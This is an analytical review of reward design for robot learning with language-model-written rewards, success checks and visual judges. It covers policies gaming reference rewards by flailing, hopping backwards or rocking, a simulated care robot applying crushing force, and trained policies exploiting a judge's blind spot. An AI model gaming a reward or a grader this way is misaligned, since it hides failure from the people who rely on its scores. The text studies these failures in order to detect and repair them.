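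Each clip showed one attempt by a policy that had learned from a machine-written reward. The raters did not know which method had produced it. They rated completion on a five-point scale and, except for Gym MuJoCo, used another five-point scale for naturalness (whether the robot did the task as they expected). The table compares completion with the benchmark score, both scaled from 0 to 1. The correlation is a rank correlation, which is 1 when ratings and scores put the clips in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

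| Benchmark | Clips | Mean score | Mean completion rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The scores track the ratings well on Meta-World, where success is easy to see, such as whether a drawer is open. The correlations are low on Assistax and HumanoidBench, apparently for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the skin, so the scores may be right where the raters were wrong. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher, because the benchmark rewards upright forward motion that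 they didn't regard as walking or crawling.

A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a policy gamed its fitness. On HumanoidBench, the correlation is also low partly because the raters gave nearly every clip a low mark, which left little difference in rank to compare. The clips that did well on one measure and badly on another are more informative. Across the benchmarks, 75 clips had high completion ratings, and 11 of those had low naturalness ratings. In those 11, the robot did the task in a way the raters hadn't expected. No method in the study was consistently both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

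### What the walking and crawling rewards pay for

Of the 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural; the high-scoring humanoids flail wildly.

The nine policies with high reference rewards and unnatural gaits show that a high reference reward doesn't rule out a gait that people reject, but they don't show that it makes one more likely. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were at the bottom of the scale, so the raters would probably have judged nine policies picked at random unnatural as well. The other 58 policies mostly failed by the reference reward too, and those failures are not examples of gaming.

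The formulas that Sferrazza and colleagues print explain how such gaits can score well. The reward for one step of walking is

$$r_{\text{walk}} = h \cdot u \cdot e \cdot s(v).$$

Here $h$ is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 metres above the ground, and $u$ is 1 when the torso is close to vertical. The speed factor $s(v)$ is 1 at 1 metre per second or faster and falls off below that, so a sprint gets the full speed factor even though the stated objective is a speed "close to 1 m/s". The effort factor $e$ penalises large motor commands, but it only varies between 0.8 and 1, so they can reduce the reward by at most a fifth.

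The formula has no term for the feet or arms. By contrast, the walking reward in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) encourages a human-like arm swing and foot contacts that follow the timing of a gait cycle.

The crawling reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{crawl}} = k\left[\,0.1\,e + 0.25\,p + 0.25\,o + 0.4\,s(v)\,\right].$$

The factor $k$ is 1 while the robot stays between the tunnel's side walls and 0 otherwise. The other new terms are $p$, for keeping the head and torso between 0.6 and 1 metre high, and $o$, for tilting the pelvis as a crawling person would. No term rewards putting hands or knees on the ground. A newer crawling reward, in *REACH* (2026), has terms for hand and knee support, symmetry in limb timing, and motors at their torque limit.

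A humanoid that holds the right pose in the tunnel and never moves earns 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6 per step, or 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The study counts a return of 700 as success and scales its scores to that bar, so keeping still is already worth 86%. Rocking can be worth more, because the speed term pays for each forward swing and takes nothing away for the backward one. A robot that swings forward at 1 metre per second for a quarter of the time collects another 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 per step. That brings it to 700 without getting anywhere. (The study's own summary calls this reward a product, like the one for walking. A product would pay very little for keeping still.)

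### Two policies that nobody trained

The nine strange gaits might instead come from the training, and the reference reward might be sound. Reinforcement learning starts from random movement and often settles on the first thing that works. If the training is at fault, a better learning algorithm would fix the problem.

The researchers' two scripted policies, the backwards hop and the rocking in place, earned about as much reference reward as the nine trained policies. The scripted policies involved no learning, so the fault lies in the measure rather than in the learning. Training a better learner on the same measure would not favour walking over these behaviours.

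The benchmark's definition of speed is also ambiguous. Sferrazza and colleagues define it in one place along a fixed direction in the world, and in another along the direction the robot faces. The backwards hop would have negative speed under the second definition and earn little, so the benchmark's code presumably uses the first. Switching to the second would stop this script, but a humanoid that turned round and hopped forwards would still get the full score.

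A different score can catch one script and miss the other. To compare reward-writing methods on these two tasks, the researchers used average forward speed instead of the reference reward, and for crawling they multiplied it by the share of time spent in the tunnel. A robot that rocks in place would fail because its average speed is about zero, while one that flails or hops forward at 1 metre per second would pass. All the methods with access to the reference reward still used it during the search, so a loop could keep a reward because it trained the behaviour that the final score would reject.

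The reference reward for walking is therefore hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. An ordinary walk at half a metre per second earns roughly half as much as a backwards hop at one metre per second, though people who asked for walking would prefer the walk. A good walk at one metre per second should earn nearly the maximum, and the scripts don't show that hopping at that speed earns more. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, and there are many more ways to stay upright and move than to walk.

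### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

In the Assistax scratching task, a care robot has to reach a random spot on a patient's right arm, press with 3 newtons and move its tool at 0.1 metres per second. A high-scoring policy pressed at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, more than a thousand times the required force.

A sum over many steps can easily hide a moment of crushing force. Hinckeldey and colleagues put the highest possible return for scratching at 1,000, or about one point for each of the 1,000 steps in an episode. If a step with the wrong force earns no reward but also no penalty, one step of crushing force lowers the policy's score by about a thousandth.

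The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 is the usual reference for safe contact between people and robots. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, its limits come from research on pain thresholds, and a robot fails if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq lists a maximum of 140 newtons for finger contact, less than a twentieth of what the simulated patient received. A draft standard for machines in general, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, limits the harder of its two classes of impact to 120 newtons. The DGUV guide covers only industrial robots and expressly excludes medical and household ones, but there is no obvious reason to allow more force on a patient than on a factory worker.

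The simulated figure is probably too high. Assistax models the arm as a rigid body with a simple shape, which keeps the simulation fast. Rigid bodies produce sharp peaks of force because they don't deform. In its measurements, DGUV represents the upper arm with a spring that compresses one millimetre for every 30 newtons. At that stiffness, a force of 3,000 newtons would compress the spring by 10 centimetres, about the thickness of the arm. A real arm would be pushed aside or injured before the force got that high. But even a tenth of the simulated figure would be about twice the limit for a finger.

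Assistax already had an optional preference reward that could expose the problem. It scores the robot on whether its force and speed stay within a range the patient prefers, and it penalises repeated poking. The scratching policy scored badly on it. No loop had used the preference reward to choose between candidates, so it worked as a held-out check that needed no human rater.

### Whether two raters are enough

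Both raters helped write the study and knew its purpose, though they didn't know where each clip came from. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 clips that both rated, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. A standard approximation puts the true correlation for naturalness between about 0.1 and 0.8, so the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. On the shared clips, the raters gave identical marks more often for naturalness (53%) than for completion (42%).

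Some evidence suggests that naturalness is harder to judge than completion. When raters saw the same clip again without warning, they repeated their earlier completion mark 84% of the time and their earlier naturalness mark 62% of the time. They reported high confidence in all 73 of their naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, but in 60% on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

The researchers concede that the study is small, but reply that they are making a negative claim, that these gaits are unnatural, and expect most people would agree. This is convincing for walking and crawling, since few people would call it natural for a humanoid to hop backwards when asked to walk. It is less convincing for the manipulation tasks, where people might disagree about how natural a gripper's path to a drawer is, and the raters themselves were often unsure.

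A more awkward objection is that the task description didn't tell the reward-writing model how the robot should walk. The model produced fast, upright movement, and one can fairly blame the people who wrote the description for the flailing arms. The researchers reply that task descriptions usually leave much of the manner unstated, and that an aligned robot has to respect it anyway. Both can be true, since the flailing can be a mistake even if the people who wrote the description are responsible for it. This dispute doesn't affect the rocking script or the force on the patient's arm, because a robot that stays in place hasn't crawled and the scratching task did specify the force.

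### Better than human, by a human's faulty measure

Ma and colleagues put "human-level reward design" in the title of their Eureka paper, and later work often reports that machine-written rewards beat human ones. Researchers test this by training one policy on each reward and comparing the two policies with a fitness function, so the claim can't be more reliable than the fitness function.

When the fitness measure is the human-written reference reward, a machine-written reward wins if it trains a policy that collects more of the human-written reward than a policy trained on that reward directly. This is possible because, as Singh and colleagues showed with their hungry and thirsty agent, the best reward to learn from can differ from the quantity the designer measures. Such a win is evidence that the model wrote a reward that is easier to learn from, but not that it understood the task better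 than the human expert, since a machine-written reward for crawling could win by teaching the robot to rock harder.

The human rewards can also be weak baselines. Lee and colleagues trained policies on HumanoidBench's human-written rewards for four other tasks, and the policies succeeded only 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 watched the videos and rated how well the robot followed the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1, giving these policies 0.25 and Eureka's 0.47. So the machine-written rewards led to better behaviour as well as more success, at least by GPT-4.1's ratings, which may miss what people would notice. But 0.47 is still a poor score, and beating rewards that rarely lead to success is little evidence of beating a good engineer. In the benchmark's original experiments, standard learning algorithms fell short of the success threshold on most tasks, which Sferrazza and colleagues attribute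 mainly to the number of joints the policy has to control.

Benchmarks can also score good behaviour as failure. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition missing from the instruction, or a check that contradicted the instruction. Such errors alone could make one reward-writing method score below another.

A claim that machine-written rewards are better than human-written ones is better supported for tasks like Meta-World's, where the score and the raters mostly agree. For walking, crawling and care, the claim needs a second measure that wasn't used to select either reward, such as contact force or ratings by people who don't know which reward trained the robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that the gap between score and naturalness will probably widen as reward-writing methods improve, unless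 naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Its experiments can't confirm this, because one model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward in the study.

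## Success checks written or judged by models

People wrote the benchmark scores that rewarded backwards hopping. A task that a language model has just invented has no such score, so a model also has to determine whether the robot succeeded, either by writing a success check or by acting as a visual judge. These two methods fail in different ways, and their errors do more harm when a search uses the results to decide what to keep.

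### How a bad attempt passes

Suppose a model has to write the check for "put the apple in the bowl". A careless version, invented here, might be:

```python
def check_success():
    return distance(apple, bowl) < 0.15    # metres
```

The 15-centimetre threshold is loose and can accept an apple on the table next to the bowl. The check also doesn't require the gripper to let go, and it accepts momentary states, such as an apple flying over the bowl on its way to the floor. A better check would require the apple to stay inside the bowl, with the gripper open, for some length of time.

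*SEES* (2026), a system that retrains robot policies on the skills they fail at most often, counts a success when its check has held for three simulation steps in a row. The training episode, which can last 720 steps, then ends, so a cup that would topple on the fourth step still counts as a success.

A check on the final state also misses what happened earlier in the episode. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated benchmark for robot arms, describes a successful episode in which the robot drops a milk jug short of the bin and puts an unrequested orange in the bin. The benchmark logs wrong grasps, drops and collisions separately because the success rate doesn't show them.

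A visual judge can see the whole attempt but not the simulator's state, so the outcome may be hidden from it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot that failed to pick up some grapes. From one camera, the grapes seem to be between the gripper's jaws, but two others show them still on the table. The judge had all three views and answered "success". In another recording, the robot drops an apple before reaching the bowl, but the judge's written reasoning places the apple clearly inside the bowl.

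In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They compare the methods by availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how much we can learn about the task from a high score). Among these methods, credibility falls as availability rises. A person's verdict is closest to the task's intent, but it is slow and expensive. Code costs almost nothing to run but is only as good as its criteria, and a learned judge covers many tasks but may fail on scenes unlike its training data. Training dozens of policies in a loop requires many verdicts, which pushes designers towards the less credible methods.

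### What selection does to an error rate

Take a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. That sounds good enough to use. Now let it judge 1,000 attempts at a hard task, of which 2% truly succeed. It passes 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so only 18 of its 67 passes, or 27%, are real. In general, for a true success rate $p$, a detection rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

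$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With the same judge, 67% of passes are real successes when 10% of attempts succeed, and 95% are when half succeed. Passes are therefore least reliable at the start of a search on a hard task, when almost every attempt fails. If only 2% of attempts succeed, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of passes to be real.

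A search also gives the judge many chances to be wrong. One run of Eureka trains up to 80 policies. If all 80 are bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{80} \approx 0.98,$$

and on average four do. A loop that keeps the best-scoring reward would then build its next round on one of those four.

Testing each policy more times helps only if the judge's errors are random. If ten verdicts are independent, a bad policy has about a one in ten trillion chance of passing all ten. But if the judge always mistakes one kind of failure for success, a policy that fails that way will pass every time.

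Training makes those blind spots matter more than the measured error rate suggests. Suppose an ordinary policy fails often, and one failure in twenty leaves the apple beside the bowl, where the careless check accepts it. The check's false-alarm rate on this policy's failures is 5%. A new policy trained on the check gets the full reward for putting the apple beside the bowl, which is easier than putting it in. After training, nearly all of its failures may be of that kind, which would bring the false-alarm rate close to 100% without any change to the check, because the rate depends on the policy as well as the check.

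### Generated checks against official ones

*SEES* measures the accuracy of generated checks most directly. Its language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, receives an instruction, the names of the relevant objects and documentation for the functions that query the simulator. It then writes a short program that checks whether the task is done. During training, the policy's only reward is a 1 when this check first confirms success.

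The tasks come from RoboCasa365, a kitchen benchmark that has its own checks. *SEES* ran both sets of checks on 900 episodes, 50 for each of 18 tasks. They agreed on 97.8% of frames and on the outcome of 95.9% of episodes. The episode average makes the checks look more evenly reliable than they were, because the two sets agreed on every episode in 13 tasks but disagreed on about 15% of episodes in the other five.

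The generated checks seem to have erred mainly by missing successes, which slows learning but gives a policy nothing to exploit. They recognised 96.4% of successful states, and their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successful and unsuccessful states, was 98.2%. If both figures cover the same states, the checks hardly ever passed a state that the official check rejected.

That is encouraging, but the 900 attempts came from a published policy that had never trained on these checks. Its attempts can expose gross mistakes, such as a check that names the wrong object or reverses a condition, but not errors that appear only in states the policy never reached. For example, the careless apple check would give the same results as a correct one if the policy always either put the apple in the bowl or dropped it a metre away.

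*SEES* has indirect evidence about policies trained on generated checks. It trains single skills on these checks, then tests whole kitchen tasks with the benchmark's own check, which is not used to train or choose the policies. On 16 kitchen tasks kept out of training, success rose from 3.5% to 6.1% with one base policy and from 6.0% to 7.1% with another. If the skills had become tricks that only satisfied the generated checks, success on whole tasks would probably have fallen. But the gains are small and could hide an exploit in one or two skills. A better test would run both checks on attempts by the newly trained policies, because training could have rewarded those policies for exploiting gaps in the generated checks.

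Yang and colleagues looked for errors without running a robot. They had OpenAI's o1 generate 812 tasks for 59 simulated scenes, each with an instruction and a success condition in code. They then had o1 compare each instruction with its success condition. It rated 76% of the tasks as aligned, 23% as partly aligned and about 1% as misaligned.

| Type of task | Aligned | Partly aligned |
|---|---|---|
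| Conjunction ("and", "or") | 91% | 9% |
| Sorting | 86% | 14% |
| Recognition | 85% | 15% |
| Spatial relations | 80% | 17% |
| Semantics | 72% | 27% |
| Counting | 60% | 38% |
| Colour | 57% | 40% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that conjunctions do well because they translate directly into code, whereas a colour has to be matched to particular objects in the scene. Counting can introduce a different error. If an instruction asks for exactly two cans on the shelf but the code tests for at least two, a robot that puts every can there passes.

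Before this audit, an automatic filter had confirmed that the code was valid, that the objects existed and that they would fit into their containers. The audit added a check that the condition means the same as the instruction, but o1 was judging its own work. If o1 misunderstood an instruction when it wrote the code, it could make the same mistake in the audit, so the 76% may be too high. Yang and colleagues say that people still need to review the generated tasks.

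### Visual judges on recorded attempts

Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or made by altering a recording. The score is again balanced accuracy, so a model that guesses or always gives the same answer gets 0.5.

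The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. If its errors were equally common on successes and failures, it would pass 77% of successes and 23% of failures. If only 2% of attempts truly succeeded, about 6% of the attempts it passed would be real successes. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since the ones in this test, and they may score higher.

Accuracy depended mostly on what the judge had to detect. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks that depended on contact. This is a problem for reward design because the judge often needs to determine whether a gripper is really holding an object.

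The five models built specially to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models, and each did worse than the model it was fine-tuned from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures. On the balanced set of recordings from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Such a judge would let few exploits through, but its verdicts would give a revision loop almost no useful information.

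Navasardyan and colleagues inspected some recordings by hand and found that judges tended to return "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. One judge's reasoning about a failed stack ends with the question of whether there is any reason to believe it failed, followed by the answer no. The researchers inspected only a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, and don't present this as a statistical result. If the tendency is general, it is worse than the opposite bias, because a search keeps false passes and discards false failures.

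More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. The same model's explanations averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. In a repeat of the test, cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, but it still scored only 0.59 on the assembly tasks.

A judge that is queried more often has more chances to report a false success. If its errors are independent, a judge that is wrong 0.5% of the time has about a 20% chance of reporting a false success when queried 45 times in one episode. *SEES* tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 243 attempts, querying it after every short burst of actions about whether the current step was complete. The model reported success in 17.7% of the failed attempts. A small network attached to the robot's own policy, and trained on demonstrations with marked endings,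 did so in only 3.3%. This doesn't fit neatly with the trade-off that Wan and colleagues describe, because the signal that took less compute was also more accurate. But neither detector was tested on a policy trained against it.

### Training against a judge that looks accurate

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained its policy on scores from Robometer, a neural network that rates recordings of robots against an instruction. They then counted outcomes using the simulator's record of which drawer had moved, which Robometer has no access to.

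Robometer passes the usual test of a judge. Given one successful and one failed attempt by the original policy, it scores the success higher with probability 0.85. But when the failed attempt opened the wrong drawer, the probability is only 0.54, hardly better than tossing a coin. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

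where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, here about 17%. The remaining 83% are mostly attempts in which little happened. Robometer tells those from successes with probability 0.91, and they dominate the average.

Robometer also passed a second common test, whether training on its scores improves the policy. Five training runs raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The difference also appeared on a real robot arm, where policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on task completion and 8.3% for the original policy.

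Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the expected score $r$ but pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original policy, the best new policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its probability under the original policy. Attempts that score above average become more common. Wrong-drawer attempts don't need to outscore successes for this to happen, because they only have to beat the average attempt, and the average attempt is a poor one.

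The mean scores are enough for a rough calculation that treats every attempt as scoring its group's mean and sets $\beta$ to 0.5.

| Outcome | Original policy | Mean score | Formula | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The chosen value of $\beta$ makes the size of the change come out about right, so the close match isn't evidence by itself. The formula does predict the pattern, in which low-scoring failures turn into both successes and wrong-drawer attempts.

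Luo and colleagues ran a stronger test on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Before training, they compared Robometer's scores for the two cubes in three arrangements and predicted that training would favour the decoy in only one. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

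The same comparison works as a check before any training. The original policy is run a few hundred times and the outcomes are labelled, to see whether a known type of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. People could label the outcomes by hand, since the check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The prediction was right in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues tried, and in seven of them it was made in advance. But someone has to think of the type of failure first. Jamming the drawer open with an elbow, for example, would not appear in the count unless the original policy had already done it.

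They also found a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer now looks as if nothing happened. With this change, wrong-drawer failures went from 14% to 16%, about the same as under the task-completion reward, and wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero. Rendering the images again without moving anything didn't help, so putting the objects back is what removes the exploit. The repair would do nothing about a robot that opened the correct drawer violently.

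Navasardyan and colleagues had the impression that judges mostly catch a robot acting on the wrong object, which seems to contradict all this. But the models and tasks differ. Telling an apple from an orange is easier than picking out the middle one of several identical drawers. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

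### When one model writes the task, the reward and the check

*AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes a task and then writes five functions for it. The model writes the success check first and uses it to guide the other four, which reset the scene, describe the state to the policy, compute an initial reward and control a scripted robot. This makes the other functions less likely to conflict with the check, and a mistake in a check is easiest to find when something conflicts with it.

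This order helps keep the functions from disagreeing about where the apple should end up, which would make the task useless. But it also copies any misreading into everything that follows. Suppose the task is to pick up a ball and the check tests only whether the ball has moved 20 centimetres. A matching reward would be given for moving the ball, so pushing it along the table would earn the reward and pass the check. The code would run, the reward would rise and the success rate would approach 100%.

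Misread tasks are easier to detect when the reward and the success check are written independently. Suppose one model writes the reward and another writes the check, and each independently misreads one task in ten. Both are wrong on 1% of tasks. On another 18%, exactly one is wrong, and the mismatch may show up as a policy that earns a high reward but fails the check. If the reward is instead derived from the check, both are wrong on the same 10% of tasks, and there is no mismatch to reveal the error.

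Errors that stop the program are much less of a worry, because nobody trains a robot on a check that crashes. When o1-mini wrote the code for AnyTask, 64% of the programs ran and 16% failed in the success check.

One version of AnyTask uses the generated check directly as the reward and trains a policy on it in 1,024 parallel copies of the scene, which gives the policy many chances to find a flaw in the check. The system then keeps only the attempts that pass the check and uses them to train the final policy, which runs on a real robot. Failures that wrongly pass therefore become examples to imitate, and at the rates used above, they would make up nearly three quarters of those examples.

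In the version of AnyTask that plans motions with code, a vision-language model also judges several attempts visually. The system monitors how well these judgments agree with the coded check, which uses only the first and last states. Because the two methods use different evidence, an attempt in which the robot pushed the ball could pass the coded check and fail the visual judgment. This works only if the model applies the intended meaning of "pick up". If the description it uses already contains the misreading, its judgment will confirm that misreading.

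*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to produce programs that control a two-armed robot. One writes a program, which the simulator runs ten times. The other, a vision-language model, inspects the recordings frame by frame and suggests where the program went wrong. The first model then revises the program using these suggestions and a log of which runs succeeded and why the others failed. The revisions stop when enough of the ten runs succeed, regardless of the vision-language model's assessment, or after five revisions. A wrong diagnosis can therefore waste a revision without letting a bad program through, but a faulty success condition would still let one through.

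Using different models for different roles doesn't make their errors independent either. In the *FailBench* results, of the attempts that Gemini 3 Flash or Google's open model Gemma 4 misjudged, 27% were misjudged by both. If their errors were unrelated, that share would be about 14%. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. All eleven models that didn't answer "failure" nearly every time misjudged the same 59 attempts.

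Separation works better when the second check uses information that the first one lacks. Robometer judges from pictures, and the simulator's record of the drawers exposed its mistake. The check in the filleting simulation caught the uncut fish because it also tested for fillet meat. *SEES* separates the roles most clearly, since a model writes the checks for training and a benchmark written by people decides whether the whole task succeeded. That requires a check that people have already written, and a task that a model has just made up doesn't have one.

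## Generated tasks that are impossible or already solved

Even a correct success check gives worthless results if the task is impossible or already solved. GPT-4 once proposed that a robot pack a shirt into a suitcase, but the simulated suitcase didn't open, so every policy fails. It also proposed opening a window that was open from the start, a task that a policy may pass without moving.

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPlayground*, give a definition of a task that helps to sort such defects. Leaving out paraphrases of the instruction, it is

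$$T = (\mathcal{A}, \rho_0, G, \ell),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated objects, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, $G$ the success check and $\ell$ the instruction. Let $p(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$, started from a random draw from $\rho_0$, satisfies $G$ before time runs out.

| Defect | Definition | Effect on training | Effect on reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
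| Cannot be built | No available objects make a scene that fits $\ell$ | The task drops out, or the robot practises something else | Raises it if failed builds drop out of the count |
| Cannot be done | $p(\pi)=0$ for every policy | Wastes computation on attempts that teach nothing | Lowers it |
| Done at the start or by accident | $p(\pi)$ is high for a motionless or random policy | The policy learns little, or learns to keep still | Raises it |
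| Done by a shortcut | $p(\pi)$ is high for a policy that skips the intended skill | The policy learns the shortcut | Raises it |

These effects can cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose a model generates 100 tasks, of which 60 are sound, 10 cannot be built, 10 are impossible, 10 need no skill, and 10 have a shortcut. The trained policies solve 30 of the sound tasks and all 20 that need no skill or have a shortcut. That is 50 of the 90 tasks that could be built, or 56%, which is close to the 50% success rate on sound tasks.

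If the team then discards every task that no policy solved, the success rate rises to 100%. This filter removes the 10 impossible tasks but also 30 sound ones, and the share of tasks that need no skill or have a shortcut rises from 22% to 40%.

### Nineteen faulty tasks out of 155

The suitcase and window examples come from *RoboGen*, by Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024). In their system, GPT-4 is given a household object, then proposes a task, sets up the scene, splits the task into steps and writes a reward for each step that needs reinforcement learning. The team inspected 155 generated manipulation tasks by hand and found 19 faulty, 13 because of the scene and 6 because of the reward.

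| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An object lacks a part or movement | 9 | A printer that can't take paper |
| Objects must fit together too precisely | 2 | Staples that don't match the stapler |
| The goal is reached at the start | 2 | Eyeglasses to be unfolded start unfolded |
| The reward is reversed | 2 | Folding a chair |
| The reward misses the intended behaviour | 3 | Knocking on a door |
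| The reward uses an undefined variable | 1 | The "standard time" for setting a clock |

Eleven tasks could not be built as described, and two were already solved. The list includes no shortcuts, but inspecting the scenes and reward code would be unlikely to reveal one.

The reward for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, and the reward for unfolding a chair encouraged folding. GPT-4 receives an object as a list of named parts and joints, and the list doesn't say which joint angle means "folded". An invented reward shows what can happen:

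```python
folded_angle = 0.0                  # in this chair, 0 means unfolded
reward = -abs(joint_angle - folded_angle)
```

If the chair starts unfolded, the reward is at its maximum before the robot touches it, and the best policy is to leave the chair alone. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake when it sets up the scene, the chair starts folded and the robot learns to unfold it. The reward then rises steadily through training, with no sign that the robot is learning the opposite skill. Misread joint angles also explain the window and eyeglasses cases.

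An error in one step can spread to the next. RoboGen runs the learning algorithm eight times on each step and starts the next step from the end state that earned the most reward. If the reward were reversed, RoboGen would start the next step from the worst of the eight end states.

Wang, Xian and colleagues also report that training succeeded in 77% of runs, averaged over 69 tasks, as judged by a person watching videos of the results. They intend this figure for tasks with correct rewards, so it leaves out much of the effect of faulty tasks. However, the 69 tasks include opening the window halfway, with 100% success, and a chair-unfolding task from the list of failures, with 50%. The team may have corrected both beforehand, but they don't mention doing so when they report the results.

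Another of the 69 tasks requires a legged robot to jump higher than 5 metres, and the robot succeeded in every run. Rising 5 metres requires leaving the ground at about $\sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 5} \approx 9.9$ metres per second, which is almost certainly too fast for a real legged robot. The perfect score probably reflects unrealistic simulated motors or a lenient judge, so it does not make the task sensible to practise.

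### What reviewers mean by a good task

The number of tasks found faulty also depends on who judges them. Suppose three people judge the same 30 tasks and pass 24, 19 and 12 of them. The most lenient and the strictest judge must disagree on at least 12 tasks.

With a spread that wide, a single reviewer's pass rate would depend as much on the reviewer's standard as on the generator. A reviewer who asks only whether a robot could finish the task will pass more tasks than one who also asks whether the goal fits the description or whether the skill is worth learning. RoboGen's count of 19 faults in 155 tasks also depends on the standard used, and a stricter reviewer might well have found more.

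RoboPlayground avoids some of this confusion by measuring different properties separately. People describe a block-building task in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into code. The team compared results with and without the system's validation stage on about 26 tasks.

| Measure | Validation off | Validation on |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 96% | 100% |
| Short trial run works | 12% | 100% |
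| Success check can be satisfied | 12% | 100% |
| People judge the task valid | 96% | 100% |
| Match between instruction and success check (out of 100) | 71.1 | 73.6 |

Validation turned a mostly broken set of tasks into one where every task worked, but the score for how well the checks matched the instructions barely changed. A task can run perfectly and still test for something slightly different from what the user asked. The score, which isn't a percentage of tasks, may be too strict, since people judged every task in the final set valid. But people also approved 96% of the tasks when only 12% worked, so their approval can't have depended on whether a task worked.

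### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the success check is correct, one successful attempt proves that a task can be done, at least from that starting state. A failure may be caused by the task or by whatever tried to solve it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection*, and their November 2026 results show how much it matters.

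The AgenticTask system uses GPT-6 Astra to create variations on existing tasks in simulated kitchens. It saved 16,450 tasks from 20,323 attempts, or 81%. Most of the unsaved attempts were software failures rather than bad tasks. Only 62% of all attempts passed the physical checks, so at least about 3,800 of the saved tasks must have failed to pass them.

A second agent, also built on GPT-6 Astra, then tried to carry out some of the tasks with a simulated robot and completed about 38%. Most of the failures don't show that a task was impossible. Of all executed tasks, the team attributed 38% to failures in the agent's planning, grasping or recovery, 12% to problems with software interfaces, and 12% to flaws in the design of the task. The design flaws are only suspected, because a pot that is too wide for the gripper may still have a handle.

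In a separate inspection, the team examined 400 generated tasks and looked for at least one complete, uninterrupted solution to each.

| Outcome | Single-skill tasks | Multi-skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 151 | 249 |
| Solution found | 34 | 1 |
| Unresolved: attempts at execution | 68 | 78 |
| Unresolved: goal or actions not yet supported | 26 | 127 |
| Unresolved: interface or restoring the scene | 20 | 43 |
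| Unresolved: evidence about the starting state | 3 | 0 |

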